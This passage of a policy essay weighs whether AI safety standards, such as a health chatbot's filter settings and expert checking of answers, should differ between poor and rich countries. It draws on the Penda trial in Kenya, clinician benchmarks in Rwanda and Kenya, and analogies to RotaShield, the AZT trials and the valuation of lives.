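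Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77). The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial didn't establish a benefit.

The raw percentages slightly favour the group without the tool, while the adjusted result favours the group with it. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but it probably arose because the clinics contributed different shares of patients to each group. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the group with the tool and only 9% of those in the group without it. The Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of the group with the tool and 13% of the other. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman for reasons unrelated to the tool,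 the raw figures would make the tool look worse than it was. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 31 of 1,200 (2.6%) | 24 of 1,200 (2.0%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attend the clinic with more failures. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The adjusted result is therefore the fairer comparison, but it depends on a statistical model, and its interval still includes the possibility of no effect. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

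The records of clinicians with the tool were again better, with an expert panel giving higher ratings to their diagnoses, treatment plans and notes in a sample of 2,000 visits. Treatment failed for only about 2% of patients, although the doctors in the earlier study had found treatment errors in about half of visits. If errors were about as common in the trial, most of them made no detectable difference within two weeks. An operator that assumed every error injured someone would greatly overestimate the benefit of catching errors.

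### Safe alerts and partial compliance

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It judged 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed 19.5%, partly followed 57.3% and ignored 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice to be unjustified.

The 4.2% doesn't count alerts that were safe but interrupted a clinician for no good reason, so it isn't a false positive rate. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who uses the tool, said in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that the advice was helpful about half the time and rarely wrong. The panel reviewed only red alerts, so its results don't show how many serious mistakes the tool marked yellow or green. Njeri said a yellow alert about a baby's raised heart rate led her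 to listen for a murmur and find a heart defect, and that she would otherwise have sent the child home. If Penda had shown only red alerts, as in its first design, it would have missed cases like this one.

Whether 4.2% is acceptable depends on what happens to patients. The trial's count of treatment failures already reflects any harm from bad alerts that clinicians followed and any benefit from good ones. The adjusted estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients (range: 13 fewer to one more). A health service could decide in advance how many extra failures it would tolerate. This result would meet a limit of two per 1,000, but a larger trial would be needed to show that a limit of 0.5 per 1,000 was met. Agweyu and colleagues set no such limit beforehand.

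Running the model cost $0.04 per patient, so if it led to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, preventing each failure would cost $8. The full cost would be higher because this figure excludes installing the tool and training staff. The reduction in failures also may not be real. In the trial, antibiotic spending was about $0.15 lower per patient with the tool, which is more than the model cost to run. However, the researchers chose this comparison after the trial, and the tool didn't measurably improve the choice of antibiotics.

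### Harms too rare for the trial to find

The trial recorded 27 hospitalisations and six deaths, none of which reviewers attributed to the tool. Fourteen patients died or were hospitalised in the group with the tool, compared with 17 in the group without it. The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool could have reduced the odds of these events by 70% or nearly doubled them.

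If the tool caused no serious harm among the 4,693 patients analysed in its group, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the true rate at roughly 0.064%. Across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that would be about 250 patients. This limit assumes that the reviewers would have recognised any harm the tool caused, which is difficult when a patient is already ill.

A larger trial would help, but Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that it would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Enrolling that many at the original trial's rate would take more than three years. The original trial tested GPT-4o, and much stronger models were available before its results came out, so the tool tested in a longer trial might no longer be in use by the time the trial ended.

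Another approach is to compare decisions about the same patient. In two Nigerian clinics, health workers wrote a care plan and could revise it after seeing AI feedback. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* compares the two plans using laboratory tests and the judgement of doctors who treated the same patients. This design shows which errors the AI prevented and which it introduced, and doesn't rely only on the health worker's notes. Finding rare harms would still require a very large number of patients.

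The results may also differ elsewhere. Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, so a clinic with weaker supervision might gain more. But such a clinic may also lack the tests, medicines or internet connection that clinicians need to act on the advice. In richer countries, the tool might add little. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* quotes a warning that its value "where baseline standards of care are already high" still needs evaluation.

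### Better answers than local clinicians'

Written tests make it easier to compare AI with the people who would otherwise give advice. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), Rutunda, Williams and colleagues collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda, who provide basic care in their communities after limited training. Local general practitioners, senior nurses and five AI models wrote answers. Senior doctors then rated the answers to 506 questions on 11 measures, including accuracy, omissions and possible harm.

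All five models scored higher than the clinicians. Google's Gemini-2 averaged 4.49 out of 5, and its English answers scored 0.83 points higher than the general practitioners'. In Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language, one model produced nothing usable, and the other four scored slightly lower than in English but still higher than the clinicians. An AI answer cost less than half a cent, over 500 times less than a nurse's ($3.80) or a general practitioner's ($5.43).

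*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from Kenya. Fifty-one doctors and five AI models answered nurses' questions. On the severity of possible harm, where a higher score means a safer answer, the doctors averaged 3.16 and the models 4.29 to 4.68. More than half of the doctors had less than a year's experience, but doctors like them often supervise nurses in Kenya's public clinics. The researchers had removed 231 poor or incomplete answers by doctors, so the real gap may be larger.

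Neither study had specialists write answers, and specialists might have outscored the AI models. The tests also favoured thorough writing. In Rwanda, clinicians' short answers scored well for leaving out irrelevant material but badly for omitting important information, some of which a health worker might have got by asking a follow-up question. However, the clinicians were simulating an advice service that health workers didn't have. Without AI, those workers may often get no answer, so the comparison may understate AI's benefit.

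A model can score well on average and still give a few dangerous answers. Even if the senior doctors had found no dangerous answers to the 506 questions, the true rate could have been as high as 0.6%. If each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked one question a day, that rate would produce about 360 dangerous answers a day. The study also did not test whether workers would follow the advice or whether patients would benefit. At Penda, trained clinicians rejected 42% of the harmful recommendations, and health workers with less training might reject fewer.

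### The price of checking every answer

Rutunda and colleagues also estimated the cost of having experts check AI advice across the country. They paid their evaluators $9.17 per assessment. Even at a tenth of that price, checking one answer per worker each working day would cost about $55,000 a day, or over $13 million a year. Each check would cost about 200 times as much as the AI answer.

Rwanda could gain more health by spending that money elsewhere unless the checks found a great deal of harm. At Pichon-Riviere and colleagues' threshold of $254 for a year of healthy life, a check that costs $0.92 has to save more than a day of healthy life on average. If each harmful answer caused a loss of 0.02 DALYs, as in the invented chatbot example, more than 18% of answers would have to be harmful for checking every answer to be worthwhile. This calculation assumes that the checkers never tire or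 make mistakes, so the true figure would be higher.

Checking a random 1% of answers would cost about $130,000 a year. If one answer in 1,000 were dangerous, reviewers would find about 140 a year, enough to estimate the rate and notice if it rose sharply. More than 14,000 other dangerous answers would still reach health workers each year. To stop those, Rwanda would need an automated check cheap enough to run on every answer, and the operators would have to choose a cut-off for that check too.

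## Should poor settings have different safety standards?

Rwanda's health service would struggle to justify checking every AI answer that health workers receive, but a rich country could afford it. If both countries follow the cost-effectiveness rule, people in the poorer one get less protection from the same product's errors. Some see this as a sensible use of scarce money and others as a double standard. Doctors and economists have had similar arguments about vaccines, drug trials and climate change.

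### Four meanings of "the same standard"

People who demand the same standard everywhere may want every country to have the same cut-off, the same error rates, or the same expected harm per user from the filter's errors. Or they may want every operator to apply the same decision rule, such as minimising the total harm from errors, to local facts.

If two countries are alike, one setting can meet all these demands. The table shows the effect of changing one fact about the poorer country. As before, the figures are invented. The health chatbot receives 100,000 messages a day from each country. A wrongly blocked question counts as 1 and a missed harm as 100. The richer country uses the middle setting, which is the best one for it.

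| Difference in the poorer country | Harms missed at the middle setting | Damage at the middle setting | Best setting | Damage at the best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 4,998 | Middle | 4,998 |
| 600 harmful messages a day instead of 200 | 120 | 12,994 | Strict | 7,970 |
| No automatic blocking, and only 600 reviews a day in random order | 117 | 11,700 | Lax | 10,000 |
| A blocked question does ten times as much damage | 40 | 13,980 | Lax | about 11,000 |

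In all three cases where a fact differs between the two countries, harm per user is more than twice as high in the poorer one if both use the middle setting. When reviewers are scarce, the error rates differ too, because reviewers stop only 41% of harmful messages instead of 80%. An operator that follows the same decision rule everywhere would choose a different cut-off in each of these cases. More frequent harm calls for a stricter filter, so poverty doesn't always justify a laxer one.

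No cut-off brings the damage in these cases down to the richer country's 4,998. To equalise harm per user, the operator would have to make some other improvement, such as a better filter or more reviewers. The only other way is to make the richer country's filter worse, which would help nobody.

The same ambiguity arises in medical research. In *A new look at international research ethics* (2000), Benatar and Singer point out that equal standards of care in a trial could mean the same drugs, the same spending on each participant or the same access to research. They call it arbitrary to compare rich and poor countries on only one of these.

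Using the same decision rule everywhere has the advantage of accounting for what happens to people in each place. But its results depend heavily on whether the operator treats a shortage of money as a local fact.

### Two countries and one filter

Suppose the chatbot's operator sends every flagged message to a reviewer, at $0.50 each. As calculated earlier, moving from the lax setting to the middle one costs $399 per DALY averted, and moving from middle to strict costs $3,350. A country with a threshold of $500 per DALY should stop at the middle setting, which misses 40 harms a day. One with a threshold of $30,000 should use the strict setting, which misses 10. Over a year, the filter in the poorer country would miss almost 11,000 more harms, a loss of 219 DALYs.

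The strict setting would cost the poorer country an extra $2,011 a day and avert 0.6 DALYs. Its health service could avert 4 DALYs by spending the same money on other care. In the richer country, that money would avert less than 0.07 DALYs if spent on other care. A year of healthy life has the same weight in both countries in this calculation, but the settings differ because a dollar buys 60 times as much health in the poorer one.

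Lower reviewer wages in the poorer country can close this gap. The strict setting is worthwhile there if a review costs less than about 7.5 cents, compared with about $4.50 in the richer country. If a review costs 5 cents in the poorer country and $3 in the richer one, both should choose the strict setting.

However, skilled reviewers are unlikely to be that cheap. In Rutunda and colleagues' study, a Rwandan nurse's answer cost $3.80. Pichon-Riviere and colleagues estimate that the median threshold in high-income countries is about 72 times Rwanda's. A nurse's answer in a rich country would have to cost more than $270 for wages to cancel out that difference.

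Who pays matters more, because a low threshold limits what a health ministry should spend but doesn't excuse a profitable company from spending more. If a ministry and a foreign company share the cost of moving to the strict setting, the ministry should pay no more than $300 a day and the company should pay the other $1,711.

### The cost of copying a rich country's standard

RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, is a strong argument for letting standards vary. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. US regulators approved the vaccine in August 1998, and officials suspended its use less than a year later. By then, doctors had reported 15 vaccinated babies with intussusception, a blockage caused by the bowel folding in on itself, according to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*.

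CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* estimates that the vaccine caused one or two extra cases of intussusception for every 10,000 babies who received it. The manufacturer withdrew it in October 1999, partly because of a belief that rehydration could prevent most of the severe complications of rotavirus in the United States.

Rotavirus killed about 20 to 60 American children a year, according to *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost*, a review of vaccine use in poorer countries. Worldwide, it killed about 453,000 children under five in 2008. Nearly all of them lived in low- and middle-income countries, where rotavirus caused about 37 deaths for every 10,000 births.

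If RotaShield had prevented half of these deaths, it would have saved about 18 children for every 10,000 vaccinated. Intussusception is also deadlier where hospitals are far away. *Removing the Age Restrictions for Rotavirus Vaccination* (Patel, Clark and colleagues, 2012) assumes that the condition kills a quarter of affected babies in the parts of Africa and Asia with high child mortality, compared with under 1% in industrialised countries. Even at that rate, RotaShield would have caused at most one death per 20,000 babies and saved more than 35 children for each one it killed.

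Nobody had shown that RotaShield would work that well in poor countries. *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* suggests that the failure to test and use it there "may have cost millions of lives". Saving that many would have required very rapid uptake, but even a much lower number would make the American standard a bad one for those countries.

*The first rotavirus vaccine and the politics of acceptable risk* (2012), which draws on meeting transcripts and interviews with six former officials and advisers, finds that US officials considered the medical evidence but also wanted to protect public confidence in other vaccines during several unrelated controversies. They foresaw that their decision would affect use of the vaccine abroad, although they didn't intend it to.

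A uniform rule caused a similar problem with the next rotavirus vaccines. WHO initially advised against starting vaccination at 15 weeks or later, because intussusception is more common in older babies. In poorer countries, where many parents bring their babies late, this age limit excluded about a fifth of the babies who came for other routine vaccines. Patel and colleagues estimated that dropping the limit would prevent 47,200 more deaths from rotavirus and cause 294 more from intussusception. WHO then recommended dropping the limit wherever the benefits greatly exceeded the risk.

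#### Lost benefits as a risk

*ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Ashoka University and the EkStep Foundation, applies similar reasoning to AI in India. It argues that a framework should count "opportunity cost as risk". Under this principle, an AI farming tool that helps large farms but leaves out smallholders with poor internet connections has a safety problem, even if it gives nobody bad advice. The paper also warns that requiring expensive, specialised audits could stifle the start-ups and public agencies that India needs.

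Safety standards designed for poor settings wouldn't always be looser. Western lists of AI risks leave out caste bias, for example, and many Indians use initials in place of names that would reveal their caste. An Indian standard for handling names might therefore need to be stricter than an American one.

Counting lost benefits also shows the harm done by delay. Suppose the health chatbot's good answers avert 5 DALYs a day (another invented figure), while missed harms add 0.8 DALYs a day at the middle setting and 0.2 at the strict one. If the operator postpones the launch for 30 days to prepare the strict setting, users lose a net benefit of 126 DALYs that the middle setting would have provided. The strict setting then needs 210 days to make up for the delay. Launching with the middle setting and upgrading later would be better, provided the operator does upgrade.

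A company could abuse this argument, because it's easy to claim benefits for an untested product. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that India has too little evidence about AI harms and that the probability of an AI failure often can't be estimated accurately. Regulators should therefore ask for evidence of benefits that is at least as good as the evidence they demand about harms. Verifying the 5 DALYs in the example would require a trial like Penda's in Kenya, which enrolled more than 9,000 patients and still didn't establish a benefit.

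### When poverty becomes an excuse

The best-known objection to local standards comes from a dispute over HIV trials in the 1990s. Doctors already knew that a long course of the drug zidovudine, or AZT, greatly reduced the chance that a pregnant woman would pass HIV to her baby. The long course cost about $800 per mother, and the poorer countries where researchers ran trials spent about $8 per person on healthcare. The researchers wanted to know whether a shorter, cheaper course would work. In most of their trials there, they gave some women a placebo, although doctors in the United States recommended AZT for all pregnant women with HIV.

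The US agencies that sponsored the studies argued that women in those places would otherwise get no preventive treatment, and that a placebo group would give the fastest and clearest answer. *The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World* (Angell, 1997) compares this defence with the one made for the Tuskegee study. Between 1932 and 1972, US government researchers observed 412 poor Black men with syphilis without treating them, even after penicillin became widely available. Defenders of that study also said the men probably wouldn't have been treated anyway. Angell warns that replacing the "best" standard with the "local" one could lead to widespread exploitation.

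The comparison is harsh, because the HIV researchers were looking for a treatment that poor countries could use, while the Tuskegee researchers wanted to watch a disease take its course. But Angell was right that the argument "they would have got nothing anyway" can be used to justify doing almost anything to neglected people.

Another problem with the argument is that it treats a country's budget as the sponsor's. In its *Letter Concerning Funding of Unethical Trials*, the consumer group Public Citizen pointed out that, of 16 trials in developing countries, one gave AZT to every group of women and six others gave it to some groups. So the sponsors could supply the drug in those countries, whatever the local health service could afford.

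#### What a population could attain

London (2001), in *Equipoise and International Human-Subjects Research*, finds a flaw in Angell's position. Angell would have accepted a trial that compared the short course with the full one, but researchers expected the short course to be less effective. By Angell's own reasoning, they would be knowingly giving some women an inferior treatment. Applied consistently, this reasoning would prevent anyone from looking for treatments that are cheaper but slightly worse.

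London proposes basing the standard on the care a population could practically attain and sustain. Researchers then couldn't use a placebo just because a poor or oppressed group lacked a cheap treatment that the researchers could easily provide. They also wouldn't have to compare every new treatment with one the country couldn't realistically keep using. The full course of AZT, for example, required mothers to stop breastfeeding, which was impractical where clean water was scarce. A trial that compared a new treatment with the full course might mostly produce knowledge for rich countries.

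Teaching slides from the NIH, the US government's medical research agency, contrast two views of the care researchers owe participants. Under the "no loss" view, researchers may provide less than the world's best care if participants don't lose any treatment they would otherwise receive. Under the "appropriate local care" view, participants must not lose any treatment they should otherwise receive.

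Even with the lax setting, the chatbot would meet a "no loss" standard, because it would avert 5 DALYs a day and cause a loss of 2, leaving its users better off on average than without it. London's test also depends on whether the company could keep a better filter running. If the company already uses the strict setting in rich countries and can easily afford the extra $2,490 a day it costs, it has little excuse for letting through 90 more harmful messages a day in a poor country.

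#### The current rule for medical research

The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), the main international statement of ethics for medical research, still requires researchers to test new treatments against the best proven ones. It allows a placebo if no proven treatment exists. It also allows one for compelling scientific reasons, but only if participants face no additional risk of serious or irreversible harm. The HIV trials would fail that condition, because HIV infection in a baby is serious and irreversible. The declaration adds that no national or international rule should reduce its protections.

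Ethicists disagree about how widely others accept this position. *The standard of care debate* (2004) argued that every national and international committee that had examined a right to the world's best care had rejected it. A reply with the same main title (2004) called this consensus a "myth".

The declaration covers research, and most chatbot users aren't in a trial, but a company that tests an early filter in a poor country to improve its product for rich ones is doing something very similar. Under the declaration, research on especially vulnerable groups must respond to their needs, and they must stand to benefit from it. Researchers should include these groups only if the work can't be done with less vulnerable people, or if leaving them out would worsen existing disparities. The declaration also requires researchers to weigh the harms of exclusion, which overlap with the lost benefits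 that concern Aggarwal and colleagues.

Low standards can also outlast the original reason for them. Public Citizen objected to "a persistent ethical double standard" in a later trial in India, in which researchers gave some babies a placebo instead of a rotavirus vaccine even though two proven vaccines were available by then.

The Indian trial and RotaShield both involved poor children and rotavirus, but the case for a local standard is much stronger for RotaShield. A poor country that accepted RotaShield's risk would have given babies protection they couldn't get in any other way. In the Indian trial, the babies in the placebo group went without protection that the researchers could have provided.

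### Valuing lives by income

Local standards are especially controversial when they are based on how much people can pay. Economists often estimate the value of preventing a death from what people will spend to reduce a small risk. *The Use of Average Damages*, part of a report by the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $10 to reduce their risk of death by one in 100,000. Together, they would pay $1 million to save one life on average. Poorer people have less to spend, so the same method gives a lower value for their lives.

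A draft chapter of the panel's 1995 report valued a life at $1.5 million in the richest countries and as little as $100,000 in poorer ones, according to New Scientist's *Global row over value of human life* (1995). Down To Earth, an Indian magazine, reported that the governments of India, China, Cuba, Brazil and Peru objected at a meeting in Geneva. According to Global Dashboard's *How much is a life worth?*, the Indian delegation had already rejected the analysis as "absurd and discriminatory", the economists had to redo their work, and the report came out six months late.

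Values of this kind have a legitimate use. Someone with very little money may have good reason to spend $10 on food instead of a tiny reduction in risk, and a local government spending that person's taxes should respect the choice. But the same figure is a poor guide when somebody else creates the risk. Rich countries had produced most of the greenhouse gases, and people's poverty doesn't entitle others to endanger them more cheaply. A foreign company that releases a poorly filtered chatbot is in a similar position.

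A cost-effectiveness threshold of $500 has a different justification, because the money a ministry saves on the filter can help people who are just as poor. If a company uses the same figure to justify a laxer filter and keeps the savings, nobody in the country benefits.

The climate panel also described calculating an average value and applying it to everyone. Suppose the chatbot company values a DALY at $30,000 in the richer country and a fifteenth of that, $2,000, in the poorer one. It would then choose the strict setting in the first and the middle setting in the second. If the countries have equal numbers of users, the average is $16,000, which justifies the strict setting in both. But if the poorer country's ministry had to pay and used the average, it would spend money on reviewers when the same money would save more lives in clinics. A common value therefore suits a company that serves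 both countries but not a ministry with a fixed budget, which should use a local threshold.

### Possible compromises

#### A minimum standard everywhere

Regulators could agree on a minimum and let each country choose any standard above it. Suppose the minimum is a sensitivity of 80%, which the chatbot reaches at the middle setting. That setting costs $479 a day more than the lax one and averts 1.2 more DALYs. At Rwanda's threshold of $254 per DALY, the same money would avert 1.9 DALYs elsewhere. Even a modest minimum can therefore do net harm if the poorest countries have to pay for it.

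A minimum works better for protections that cost little per user, such as testing the filter in the local language before launch, publishing its error rates, and giving an emergency number with every refusal. Stricter requirements make sense for the worst harms. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, recommends matching safeguards to consequences. It prioritises a prompt response to frequent harms that spread quickly. It calls for tests before deployment and a way to shut the system down when harms could be widespread and hard to reverse.

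#### Payment by global providers

A company could use income from rich countries to pay for better filters in poor ones. For the chatbot, the strict setting costs an extra 2 cents per message. If the company handles nine messages from rich countries for each one from a poor country, it could cover the extra cost by charging about a fifth of a cent more for each message from a rich country.

The ministry might object that it could avert almost seven times as many DALYs if the company gave the money to clinics instead. That is a strong objection if the company would do so, but a company that doesn't intend to fund clinics can't cite them as a reason to spend less on its filter. Even if it would fund them, the people the clinics help may not be the people the chatbot harms, and a company has a particular duty not to injure people with its own product.

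Compulsory payments could also make companies leave countries where they earn very little. A regulator could reduce that risk by phasing in the stricter setting as a company's local use grows, because the fixed costs of a better filter are then spread over more people.

#### Local decision rights

People who bear a risk should have some say in whether to accept it. The *Declaration of Helsinki* requires ethics committees in both the sponsoring and host countries to approve an international study. Researchers remain responsible for participants' safety even when participants have consented.

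Local approval and consent may not be enough to justify a different safety standard, because consent protects people less when their only alternative is no treatment. Angell describes how the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* debated whether to publish a trial in Uganda that gave some people with HIV a placebo instead of drugs to prevent tuberculosis. The participants had consented, and committees in Cleveland and Uganda had approved the study. This helped persuade the editors to publish, but they still had some misgivings.

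Poorer countries could weigh RotaShield's risks for themselves, but that did them little good once the manufacturer had withdrawn the vaccine. A ministry that has to choose between a lax chatbot and no chatbot has little real choice either. It needs several filter settings to choose from, with the local error rates and price of each. The ministry also has to represent the people at risk. A government might accept a lax filter because it wants foreign investment, and strangers whom a chatbot's user injures never agreed to the risk.

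#### Expiry dates

A regulator could allow a lower standard for a fixed period and require new evidence to extend it. In the two-country example, the strict setting becomes worthwhile for the poorer country when a review costs less than 7.5 cents. If the price starts at 50 cents and halves every year, it will fall below that level in just under three years, so a three-year exemption would be reasonable. Without an end date, the operator could keep the middle setting long after reviews had become cheap enough to justify the strict one.

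A new assessment may also support the local standard. Estimates of yearly rotavirus deaths fell from about 450,000 in 2008 to about 200,000 in 2015, which weakened the original case for dropping the age limit on the vaccines. *Mortality reduction benefits and intussusception risks of rotavirus vaccination* (Clark, Tate and colleagues, 2019) therefore repeated the calculation for 135 low- and middle-income countries. It found that three doses without an age limit could prevent about 74,000 deaths and cause about 201. Even under pessimistic assumptions about hospital access, the vaccines would prevent 168 deaths for each one they caused.

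Of these compromises, having the provider pay narrows the gap in the two-country example the most, because the country no longer has to choose between funding the filter and funding its clinics. An expiry date is the best safeguard when nobody outside the country will pay.

### Harms that cross borders

The case for local standards depends on the people who accept a higher risk also being the ones who bear it. That is roughly true of bad medical advice but not of help with a cyberattack, because an attacker can use a chatbot in one country to shut down a hospital in another. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) makes this point about AI in general, arguing that individual countries struggle to constrain AI with their own rules, yet none can avoid its effects.

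Attackers can also look for the weakest filter. Suppose ten countries use the strict setting and one uses the lax setting. An attacker who can connect through any of them will choose the lax one, where the filter catches 50% of harmful requests instead of 95%. With five independent attempts, the attacker has a 97% chance of getting at least one request through, compared with 23% at the strict setting. The ten strict filters still help against careless attackers, but they do little against one who looks for the weakest filter.

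The two-country calculation also changes if the strict setting still averts 0.6 DALYs a day but 95% of that benefit goes to people in richer countries. The poorer country would then spend $2,011 a day to avert 0.03 DALYs among its own people, or about $67,000 per DALY, which no poor country's health ministry should pay. At a threshold of $30,000 per DALY, the other 0.57 DALYs are worth about $17,000 a day to the richer countries. They would gain even if they paid the full $2,011, and it would be unfair to make the poorer country subsidise their safety.

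A common minimum is therefore much easier to defend for weapons and cyberattacks than for everyday medical questions. A filter with a separate cut-off for each category can apply the minimum to some categories and let standards vary in others. The company that runs the model is usually best placed to enforce the minimum, since it can apply the same filter wherever a request comes from.

A strict minimum standard will still block some legitimate work by virologists and security engineers in poor countries, who may have no good substitute for the filtered system and may lack the documents that vetting schemes require. If richer countries want the strict standard for their own protection, they should help pay for vetting that accepts local evidence, such as a letter from a university or a public hospital.

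Countries also differ in their ability to test whether a filter works. The World Internet Conference's 2026 report examined public information on 24 countries and found that most were better prepared in their institutions than in technical testing and verification. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. The report recommends sharing test tools, methods and case studies with countries that lack them. A country that can't test a filter in its own languages can't tell whether a company meets the common minimum there, and attackers may find the filter's weaknesses before the government does.
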